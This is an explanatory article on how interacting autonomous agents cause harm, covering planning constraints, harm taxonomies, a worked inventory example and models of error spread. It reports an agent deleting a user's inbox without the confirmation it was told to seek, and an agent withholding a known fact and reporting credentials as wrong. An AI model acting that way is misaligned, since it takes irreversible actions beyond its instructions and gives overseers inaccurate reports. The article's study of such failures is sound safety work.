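# Harms from incorrect behaviour of autonomous agents that interact

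## What autonomous agents are and what counts as incorrect behaviour

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each step. Examples include a trading program that watches prices and places orders, and a warehouse robot that finds its own way to a shelf and brings back a crate. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can book travel, edit code or answer customers. Agents that behave incorrectly can lose money, destroy or expose data, break computer systems and injure people. When several agents work in the same place, each acts partly on what the others have done, which creates more ways for things to go wrong.

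No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems being more agentic the more complex their goals and surroundings are and the more they plan and adapt on their own.

### Agents, principals and shared environments

Agents that run on language models work in a cycle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and begins again. A coding agent with a failing test to fix might plan to look at one file, run a command, read the error, and plan again. The model does the planning, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the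 model's output into real commands and feeds the results back in. The harness can also pause for a person's approval, so agents vary in how autonomous they are. On this account, a system that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent.

Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to language-model agents but note that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have such cycles too. The trading program has the same basic cycle, but it may only be able to buy, sell and cancel. A language-model agent with access to a command line can do whatever that computer permits, so it can cause a wider range of damage.

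The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The trading program's principal is the investment firm, the robot's is the warehouse operator, and the language-model agent's is the employee who typed the request. The employer is also a principal of the language-model agent, and may prefer a cheaper flight when the employee wants a more convenient one.

A shared environment is anything that several agents read from or act on. Trading programs share a market, robots share a warehouse floor, and language-model agents often share a folder of files or a calendar. Mälardalen University's *When Machines Work Together* (2026) describes a construction site where excavators dig, loaders move the material and transport vehicles haul it away, increasingly under software control. A problem there can be as simple as one machine starting to load before the next is ready.

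Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what another does or knows, even if they exchange no messages. Trading programs from rival firms form such a system because each one's orders move the price that the other reads, whereas ten identical robots in ten separate warehouses do not. Copies of one program count as separate agents if they run side by side, because each has its own record of what has happened. Few organisations yet build these systems on purpose, but agents working for different colleagues already work in the same documents and code.

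### What "incorrect" is measured against

An agent behaves incorrectly when it does something its principal did not intend or had no right to order. Judging this means considering the instruction, the intention behind it and the rights of other people, which can conflict.

Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox without asking, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. By her account, the agent had worked correctly on a small dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

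An agent can also behave incorrectly while following its instructions exactly. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the hypothetical example of a "softbot", or software robot, whose user orders it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no copy on tape. The order did not forbid this, but the user had taken for granted that the softbot would not do it.

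Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant and how an agent interpreted it when it acted. They illustrate a related failure with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot accurately passes the request to a booking agent, but the message doesn't give a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes, as is usually true, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Better wording would have prevented this mistake, but no instruction can list everything an agent should leave alone or ask about, so agents will always have to rely partly on intentions that the principal hasn't stated.

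The rights of others matter because a principal may be content with an action that hurts somebody else. In Weld and Etzioni's other example, a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, where they endanger drivers. A principal may also order something that nobody has the right to order. Suppose a trader sets a program to place orders it will cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. The program does what the trader asked and intended, but its behaviour is still incorrect, so a principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent behaved well.

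An agent can behave incorrectly without causing harm, as when a robot turns into the wrong aisle and loses ten seconds. Reid and colleagues also describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions by different agents, with no decisive error.

### Weld and Etzioni's two conditions

The title of the 1994 paper comes from Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots had to put protecting humans above obedience. Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how a planning program could check its actions against a similar rule before it acted. They proposed two kinds of conditions that a user could give an agent in advance.

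The first, which they wrote as *dont-disturb*, names something the agent must never upset, even for a moment. In their example, every file must either still exist on disk or have a copy on tape. To state this exactly, let W₀ be a logical description of the world when the order arrives, and Wⱼ the description after the agent's j-th action. A plan of n actions respects dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance Cθ of the condition (one particular file, say) and every step j from 1 to n:

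if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. The agent is responsible only for new violations. For example, if everyone can already read a private file when the agent receives the order, the agent does not have to restrict access to it.

*Restore* is weaker because it lets the agent violate the condition while it works, provided the condition holds again by the end. An agent that searches old mail may decompress the files it needs, but restore(compressed(f)) requires it to compress them again afterwards. Formally, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then either Wₙ ⊨ Cθ after the last action or the goal rules Cθ out. Direct orders therefore override *restore*. They do not override *dont-disturb*, so the softbot must refuse to free the disk if the only way to do it is to delete precious files.

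The planner applies the rule each time it considers adding an action. Take the deletion of a document called paper.tex that has no tape copy. The planner has four possible responses to the threat:

- It can disavow the threat if the damaging effect already held at the start. Here the file exists, so this fails.
- It can confront the threat if the damage occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure they do not arise. Deletion removes the file in all circumstances, so this fails too.
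- It can evade the threat by making the rest of the condition true, which here means copying the file to tape.
- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the condition. Tidying up is harder to guarantee, because the planner finds a way to reach the goal before it plans the cleaning. If that method leaves a permanent mess, the second stage cannot undo it. Weld and Etzioni found that this seldom mattered in their software and kitchen examples, since most actions there are easy to reverse. This limits the result, because an agent's mistakes are most serious when its actions are irreversible.

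The bigger limit is the assumption that the agent has complete and correct information at the start, that its actions have predictable effects, and that it is the only cause of change in the world. A multi-agent system breaks the last assumption by definition. For example, two softbots that both obey the tape rule could together destroy a file stored on disk and on tape, even though each plan passes the test on its own. One deletes the disk copy because the tape copy exists, and at the same moment the other erases the tape because the disk copy exists.

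Weld and Etzioni knew their assumptions were strong, and they listed a changing world and incomplete information among the open problems. They also considered widening the conditions so that an agent would clean up after other people or agents, or stop them from doing damage, but they doubted this would work. An agent that does not know what others are trying to achieve might tidy away their unfinished work, or spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its task.

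### The workshops, and accident versus manipulation

Researchers considered the case of several agents in a workshop series called Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems, which ran from 2004 to 2006. At the first workshop, in New York, Kroll-Peters (2004), in *Applying Security Standards to Multi Agent Systems*, reported on certifying a multi-agent framework under the Common Criteria, a security standard. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) collects 22 papers from the series, including Weld and Etzioni's. Another paper in the collection, *Towards Safe Coordination in Multi-agent Systems*, by Raja, Barley and Zhang, addresses the difficulty that Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper left open. They wanted an agent to keep its overall performance predictable even when its interactions with other agents are unpredictable, and called this conservative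 design.

The published description of the volume lists financial cost, loss of data, and injury to humans or systems as harms that incorrect agent behaviour can cause. These were more predictions than records of losses, because the applications considered were mostly prospective. NASA had proposed missions in which groups of agents would reason about their own safety in space, and industry wanted agents that could find suppliers and negotiate contracts with them.

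Barley and colleagues also distinguished security from safety. They defined security as a system's ability to deal with threats that other agents or systems cause intentionally, and safety as its ability to deal with every other threat to its goals. The distinction is useful, but these definitions omit harms that do not threaten the system's own goals, such as an oil slick on the highway when the goal is to fill a pothole. It is better to distinguish the two by the source of the harm. Safety then concerns accidental harm, whoever suffers it, and security concerns harm caused by someone manipulating the agent. A warehouse robot that hits a worker because of a faulty sensor is a safety matter, but the same collision is a security matter if an intruder altered the robot's map.

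Accidents and attacks differ in what one can infer from past experience. Last year's accident rate is some guide to next year's if conditions stay the same, but an attacker who finds a weak check will exploit it again. The same weakness often allows both. In what Reid and colleagues call the confused deputy, an agent without permission for an action gets a more privileged agent to perform it, because the privileged agent treats the request as authorised. The requesting agent may have misread its own task, or an outsider may have planted the request.

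The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar present-day scheme but draws the boundaries differently. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions correspond roughly to safety. Malicious use is mostly different from manipulation, since the ill-intentioned party is often the user, who uses the system to defraud or blackmail others.

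### From condition to harm

A condition in the way people set up an agent can lead to a failure, which can lead to harm. A condition is a feature of the set-up that makes failure more likely without being a failure itself. A failure is what goes wrong when the condition takes effect. Harm is the loss that a real person or organisation then suffers. Reid and colleagues use the terms risk factor, failure mode and consequence. Consequence is broader than harm because it also includes failures of governance, such as being unable to establish which agent did what.

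In the travel booking example, the condition is an incomplete free-text message, the failure is the booking agent's wrong assumption, and the harm is the money spent on a ticket the contractor cannot use. A form with compulsory fields would be a safeguard against the failure, because the booking agent would see that the departure airport was blank and ask for it. A free cancellation period would be a safeguard against the harm after the failure had occurred. Reid and colleagues call the first kind of safeguard a prevention control and the second a recovery control. They add two supporting kinds, which are the logs and identity records that other safeguards depend on, and the tests that check whether the safeguards work.

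Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, argues that monitoring should focus on an agent's actions in real time because these directly cause incidents, while design and context shape when and how failures occur. This seems right for a single agent, but when several agents interact it is harder to trace how a failure leads to harm. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) observed in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* that failures can lead to accidents through many complex sequences, especially in systems with many autonomous parts. One condition can produce several failures, each of which may also depend on other conditions. How much protection is justified depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, so the same failure can call for heavy safeguards in one setting and almost none in another.

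### Who governs the agents

The available safeguards depend on who has authority over the agents, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings on that basis. In singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as an insurer does when it runs its own claims-processing pipeline. It can set permissions, change the handoffs (the points where one agent passes work to another) and shut the system down. In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under common rules, such as an online marketplace with terms that bind every participant. Each organisation controls only its own agents and relies on the common rules for the rest. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority, and an organisation has to treat an unknown agent as untrustworthy until it can verify something about it. The conditions that cause problems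 in the more controlled settings also occur in the less controlled ones.

The scheme was made for language-model agents, and Reid and colleagues do not claim that it covers other kinds. Older systems fit it fairly well, though. For example, a fleet of robots in one company's warehouse is under singular governance, and trading programs on an exchange with binding rules are close to the federated case.

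Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the looser settings by choosing to operate there. This is doubtful, because they also warn that when a customer sends an agent to a service meant for humans, the system then contains an agent that the organisation does not govern. The organisation may not have chosen this or even noticed it. A company can therefore believe it is in the first setting, with the power to correct every mistake, when some of its transactions already involve agents outside its control. Once an agent has committed a payment or sent data to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse the action alone. It has to ask the other side or take legal action, and both take far longer than the agent took to act.

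## Classifying the harm

It helps to classify a possible harm before estimating its size, because losses such as a misdirected payment and a deleted customer file cannot be compared until each has a unit. Most of what agents can damage falls into four categories: money, data, computer systems, and people together with physical property. The category depends on what somebody lost, regardless of the agent's mistake, so a trading program and a chatbot that each waste £5,000 are classified together.

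Each category has its own unit:

- For money, the unit is the amount still missing after recovery. An agent that pays £5,000 by mistake and gets £4,000 refunded has caused a loss of £1,000, plus whatever it cost to obtain the refund.
- For data, it is the number of records that the agent destroyed, altered or disclosed, with a note of whether anyone can restore them. A backup can bring back a deleted record, but it is no help with a disclosed one, because the recipient still has it.
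- For computer systems, it is the hours of outage and the number of users affected. These should stay separate. Ten people locked out for a hundred hours and a thousand people locked out for one hour give the same product, but they are different problems.
- For people, it is the severity of injury and the number injured. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cite an equipment standard that grades injuries as slight, moderate or severe. Damage to physical property takes the cost of repair or replacement.

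### What the longer lists add

Many longer lists exist. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and object that almost all of them name risks without showing how to test for or measure them.

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes a list of harms made specifically for agents. It presents a classifier, a model that reads the record of what an agent did and gives each unsafe record three labels: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what real-world harm followed. Four of the ten possible harm labels correspond roughly to the categories above: financial and economic harm, privacy and confidentiality harm, security and system integrity harm, and physical and health harm. The other six are psychological harm, reputational harm, harm to the information environment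 and society, harm to public services, unfairness, and "functional and opportunity harm", which covers work that an agent did badly or not at all.

The correspondence is inexact in two places. The privacy category covers exposure, disclosure and misuse of information, so destruction of records alone does not clearly fit any category. The security category includes making a system more vulnerable to attack, which allows later harm but is not yet a loss.

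Two of the other six are not really separate kinds of loss. Psychological harm can be classed as injury to people, as Perset and Aranda do. Harm to public services mostly describes who suffers. An outage of an emergency telephone line still counts as an outage, although its length and the number of users affected badly understate the harm. The remaining four are reputation, fairness, the information environment and work left undone, and each is hard to measure for a different reason.

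The OECD's *Name it to tame it* contrasts financial loss, which people can count, with reputational harm, which is harder to quantify. Damage to a firm's reputation tends to appear months later as lost sales, which may have other causes. Unfairness shows up only across many decisions, so one refusal by a lending agent reveals little until someone compares refusal rates between groups of applicants with similar finances. People harmed by false information may never find out. Agents that post thousands of slightly false product reviews mislead buyers who do not know they read one, and nobody can say what those buyers would have bought otherwise. Assessing the harm from work left undone requires a guess about what would have happened if the agent had done it. An agent that misses a tender deadline has lost the firm the contract only if the firm would have won.

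These harms still belong in an assessment. If one leads to lost money or an injury, it can be measured in the usual unit. Otherwise, a description without a number is better than a zero, which a later reader would take to mean that nothing happened.

Harm categories also differ from list to list. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI risks by severity, classifies loss of confidentiality, productivity and opportunity as financial and business harm, but loss of privacy as a human-rights harm. A leak of customer data is therefore a financial harm to the firm and a human-rights harm to its customers. This is defensible, but totals from lists with different categories are not comparable. The lists also keep growing. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) and *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) both add a harm category to the Shanghai list for a single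 agent program, OpenClaw.

Even with a fixed list, labelling is difficult. The Shanghai researchers tested models on 250 artificially generated unsafe agent records. The best general-purpose model chose the right harm label 38.0% of the time, and the best of the laboratory's own classifiers, trained on the list, was right 59.2% of the time. Guessing among ten labels would give about 10%. Deciding whether a record was unsafe was much easier, and one of the laboratory's classifiers did so correctly in 92.8% of cases.

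Four models voted on the reference labels, and people settled the ties. Three of those models also took the test, and they matched the agreed harm label only 31% to 35% of the time. Differences in prompting may explain some of the disagreement, but the low match rate suggests that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Each record could also have only one main harm label, even if the agent had caused several harms. A longer list of harms is therefore more useful for reminding people what to look for than for counting how often each harm occurs.

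### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's definitions separate harm that has happened from harm that could happen. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, that comes from how people develop or use AI systems, or from a malfunction in those systems, and that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
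- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" harm. Near misses are therefore hazards. Incidents more severe than ordinary ones are classed as serious incidents, such as a death, or as disasters, which disrupt a community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

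The definitions suit groups of agents well because they expressly include events that arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, and because the word "use" covers harm from systems that have not malfunctioned. The harms fit the four categories less neatly. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property, but damage to a person's reputation counts as a violation of rights. An outage at an ordinary company is not a disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would count as harm to property, if at all.

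Some older machines may fall outside the definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A warehouse vehicle that follows fixed rules may not meet this definition, but it can injure a worker just as badly. The four categories apply to both kinds of machine.

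### Four questions to ask of any harm

Two harms of the same category and size can differ greatly in how much they matter. Answering four more questions reveals most of the difference.

Harms can be classified by whether anyone can undo them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence from a chatbot, but nothing can filter an email that an agent has already sent or a file that it has already deleted. They call agent actions irreversible, but this is not true of all of them. A deleted file can be recovered while a backup exists, and a supplier may cancel an order that it has not yet dispatched. It is therefore more useful to record who can reverse the action, until when, and how much money or effort that would take.

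*How fast does it happen?* Speed matters relative to the time a person needs to notice and step in. Staff who arrive at nine can't stop a mistaken order that ships at six in the morning. Li and colleagues add that harm can compound when an agent takes many steps in sequence. Slow harm is not necessarily safer, because a small daily error can continue for a year if nobody checks the figures.

Harms can be classified by who bears the loss, which may be the principal, a counterparty (the other side of a transaction) or an outsider who had no dealings with either. The principal chose to run the agent and can insure against its mistakes, and a counterparty agreed to a contract. An outsider made no such choice, and the principal has little reason to look for losses that fall on outsiders. This classification doesn't cover whether the law would compensate any of them.

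*Is the harm concentrated on a few people or spread over many?* An agent that takes £100,000 from one family and an agent that takes 10p from each of a million customers cause the same total loss. The first may ruin the family, while the second only annoys each customer but can go on for longer because hardly anyone will complain about 10p. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

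Averages hide concentrated harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an auditing firm, show this with published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The test put people's email addresses into the model's context and measured how often the model disclosed them. The rate was 0% when the model had no example of disclosure to copy, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The average, 45%, would hide both the model's refusal to disclose addresses without an example and its high disclosure rate after three. The firm therefore grades by the worst result and calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data. An assessor of agents can likewise report the worst-affected person's loss beside the total.

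The auditors also grade the same rate differently depending on how much the people involved know. Disclosure of information that a user typed in reaches the top severity at a rate of 60%. Disclosure of personal data that the model memorised in training reaches it at 30%, because the user does not know that the model holds the data.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a company runs four agents. The stock agent reports a shortage of 1,200 units when the true figure is 120. The buying agent orders 1,200 units at £8 each and spends £9,600, which is £8,640 more than necessary. The records agent overwrites the stock table with wrong figures. When the goods arrive, a robot stacks the 1,080 surplus units in an escape route.

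Suppose also that the supplier takes the surplus back at £6 a unit and that the company pays £300 for the return journey. The loss after recovery is then:

£8,640 − (1,080 × £6) + £300 = £2,460

The backup restores all but 150 of the stock table's 4,000 records. The ordering system is offline for two hours during the repair, which stops 30 employees from working. A supervisor clears the escape route after four hours, and nobody is hurt. The supplier has run out of stock, so another of its customers waits an extra week for a delivery.

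| Consequence | Category | Size | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess order | Money | £2,460 after recovery | Mostly, by returning the goods | The company |
| Overwritten stock table | Data | 150 records lost | No, unless staff can reconstruct them | The company |
| Ordering system offline | Computer systems | 2 hours, 30 users | Service returns, but the lost time does not | The company and its staff |
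| Blocked escape route | People (a hazard so far) | No injuries, 4 hours of exposure | Yes, until there is a fire | Staff and visitors |
| Another customer's delay | Money, amount unknown | 1 week | No | An outsider |

The consequences also differ in speed. The company has days to cancel the order before the goods arrive. The blocked route does no damage for four hours, but a fire during that time could make it deadly within minutes. Under the OECD's definitions, the blocked route is a serious hazard because it could plausibly lead to a death. It may already be an incident if blocking the route breached a legal duty that protects workers' rights.

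### Where classification goes wrong

These figures are easy to double count. Someone who lists £8,640 of excess spending and then £8,640 of unwanted stock has counted the same money twice. The same can happen with the 150 lost records. If staff spend a day retyping them, the wages for that day are a cost of the data loss, so an assessor who adds those wages to the money total should not also put a price on the records.

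*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form on which a reporter can tick several types of harm for one incident, which is sensible because one event can cause several separate losses. However, the form's options for quantifying harm include both economic losses and compensation. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to whoever pays, so adding the two counts the same loss twice. The OECD's monitor can also count a whole event twice. It collects incidents from news reports, and according to its methodology, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

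People also confuse the failure with the harm. The tenfold error in the stock report is the most striking mistake in the example, but it would have caused no loss if the buying agent had asked a person to confirm the order. The Shanghai researchers designed their scheme to separate failures from harms, yet they confuse them too. Their sample output for an agent that runs a command to erase a computer's files lists "Improper Tool Use", a type of failure, as the harm, and lists a type of harm as the source of the risk. A practical check is to ask who is worse off and by how much. If nobody is, the entry is a failure or a hazard.

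Sorting harms by cause leads to the same confusion when the aim is to estimate the size of a loss. Li and colleagues classify tool-related harms by root cause, which helps people prevent future harms. But their ten categories include both "multi-agent risks" and "privacy and data risks", and an agent that passes private records to another agent without authorization fits both.

Losses to people outside the company are the easiest to miss. The company's accounts would show £2,460, some retyping and two lost hours, but not the other customer's week of waiting or the visiting delivery driver who spent part of the afternoon in a building with a blocked exit. The reporting form does little to correct this. It requires the type and severity of harm, but the fields for who was affected and for incidents involving several interacting AI systems are optional. An assessor can find some of the people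 left out by listing everything the agents changed, such as the supplier's stock and the escape route, and asking who else relies on it.

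## Tracing how one agent's error spreads to others

An agent's error does more harm when other agents rely on it. The stock agent's tenfold mistake, for example, did no harm until the buying agent placed an order. Groups of agents can also cause harm when none of them has made an error, but the five routes below all begin with one. Agents can lose or misread information when they pass work on. They can accept an earlier mistake and build on it, or make the same mistake separately because their models are alike. They can also go along with a mistaken majority, or act on a request that no authorized person or agent made. An assessor can look for each route in a system's design before anything goes wrong.

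### Handoffs

An agent that receives a message usually sees only that message, not everything else the sender knew. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run in which a supervisor agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent read in the app's documentation that the username was the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the credentials were wrong and did not mention the phone number. The supervisor did not ask for details, so the logins kept failing and the task failed.

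To find out how often such failures happen, six experts read 150 records of runs from five multi-agent programs working on programming and mathematics tasks. They started without a fixed list of failure types and ended with 14, in three categories. Three people then separately labelled a sample of the records and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Finally, a language model applied the definitions to 1,642 records from seven programs. Its agreement with the human labels was lower but still good, at 0.77.

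| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task as specified (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong check (9.1%), missing or incomplete check (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

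The mix varies between programs. In a smaller set of 210 records, with 30 from each program, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

Five of the 14 types directly involve lost information: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up only about 15% of the failures. But Cemri and colleagues counted failures and did not measure the harm they caused. A repeated step mostly wastes computing time, whereas a misread handoff can send a payment to the wrong account, so the shares are a poor guide to which failures do the most harm. The runs also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

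An agent can lose information even when it works alone. When its history grows too long, the surrounding program summarises it, and Li and colleagues warn that the summary can silently drop a safety instruction, as may have happened with Summer Yue's inbox. A message to another agent is also a summary, so it can lose instructions in the same way. For example, an agent told to clear out the old mail but ask first might reasonably shorten this to "Clear out the old mail".

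Reviewers of a system's design should check what each message must contain, whether the receiving agent can read the original request, and whether it can ask a question and wait for the answer. If agents can only pass work forwards, the receiver has to guess when something is unclear.

### Cascades

If a task takes 50 steps and each step is right 99% of the time, all 50 succeed only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), assuming that the steps fail independently and nobody repairs a mistake. A check after every step that catches half of the errors raises the success rate to about 78%, and one that catches 90% raises it to about 95%.

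An error can also multiply, because several agents may read the same output. The spread number R is the average number of further errors that one error causes. If three agents read each output and each accepts an error with probability 0.3, then R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The first error causes 0.9 further errors on average, those cause 0.81, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

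If each error spreads to an average of R = 0.9 other agents, one error leads to about 10 in total, counting the first. Lowering the probability that a reader accepts an error from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces R to 0.6 and the total to 2.5, so cutting the acceptance rate by a third removes three quarters of the errors. When R is above 1, errors keep multiplying until, for example, a check or a person stops them, or too few agents remain that have not accepted the error.

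These are averages, and single cases vary a lot. With three readers and an acceptance rate of 0.3, the chance that none of them accepts the first error is 0.7³, or about 34%. A few test runs in which an error did not spread are therefore weak evidence that the system contains errors well.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a similar model to groups of language-model agents. They followed one false statement at a time and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output stated the falsehood or depended on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t. In each round the agent drops the statement with probability δ, and each agent that it reads and that has adopted the statement passes it on with probability β. The model is:

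sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t)), where j runs over the agents that i reads

The first term covers agents that keep the falsehood, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. While few agents have adopted it, fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the sⱼ. If every agent reads k others, the falsehood then grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βk per round, so it spreads when βk is greater than δ. The ratio βk/δ is the spread number adjusted for time, because an agent keeps the falsehood for 1/δ rounds on average and can pass it on in each. When agents read different numbers of others, Xie and colleagues replace k with the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom.

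| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents that had adopted the falsehood at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers in a chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh of peers | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values of δ are the most worrying part because agents almost never dropped a falsehood once they had adopted it. As a result, nearly any group whose members read each other is over the threshold. The peers in the mesh were much less likely to pass the falsehood on in any one round, but almost all of them had adopted it by the end.

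The researchers planted the falsehoods and fitted the curves to the same runs used to judge the fit, so the good fit shows that the equation can describe the spread, but not that it can predict it. The threshold is also not useful for a strict one-way pipeline. Such a pipeline has no loops, so the eigenvalue is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, yet a single error can still reach the last agent and do harm without multiplying.

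*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a method for predicting how errors spread. The method measures how each agent in isolation responds to errors, then combines the measurements according to how the agents connect. The experiments support using it to judge which of two workflows spreads errors more, but it is less suited to forecasting how many errors will occur.

An assessor can roughly estimate R by taking the number of readers from the system's design and measuring the acceptance rate with a test. The number of readers should include every agent that reads a shared file or log, since these are easy to forget. If an agent receives 100 inputs that each contain a known mistake and repeats the mistake in 30 cases, its acceptance rate for that kind of mistake is about 0.3.

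### Correlated errors

Several agents can make the same error without passing anything to one another. This matters most when a system asks several agents the same question and takes the majority answer. If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Suppose instead that something misleads all three voters on 5% of questions, and that each errs independently on about 5% of the rest. Each voter is still wrong about 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 5.7% of the time, and adding more voters would not push the error rate below 5%.

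Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

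In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but it is still just as much of a problem for voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives no way to tell which one.

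Correlated errors also make models worse at checking each other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same company, which is common in practice because organisations tend to buy from one supplier.

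The same people can also suffer repeatedly. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Many of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so the gap does not measure error. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

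Listing the model, developer and information sources of each agent meant to provide a second opinion can reveal this route. The sources matter as much as the models, since two very different models may both repeat an error they read on the same web page.

### False consensus

Agents that see each other's answers before giving their own can settle on a wrong answer that few of them would have given alone. Xie and colleagues call this false consensus if the share of agents holding a falsehood stays above a threshold for several rounds, which distinguishes it from a passing mistake.

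In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, participants who heard everyone else give the same wrong answer went along with it on about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the experiment to language models by showing a model the answers of seven earlier participants, who all chose the same wrong option, and then asking it to answer without reasoning.

Every model in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed to its peers to some degree. Conformity was strong when the suggested answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far away. Ten peers generally had no more effect than five, and in many cases had less. These results suggest that plausible errors spread most easily. If the correct stock count is 120, for example, agents may accept 130 more readily than 1,200. The results also suggest that a small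 group is not much safer than a large one, and that a series of small steps could move a group far from the truth.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will stop errors from spreading between agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that better models make the problem worse. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models write more persuasive explanations, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them. However, better models may also make fewer initial errors, leaving the group fewer to agree on.

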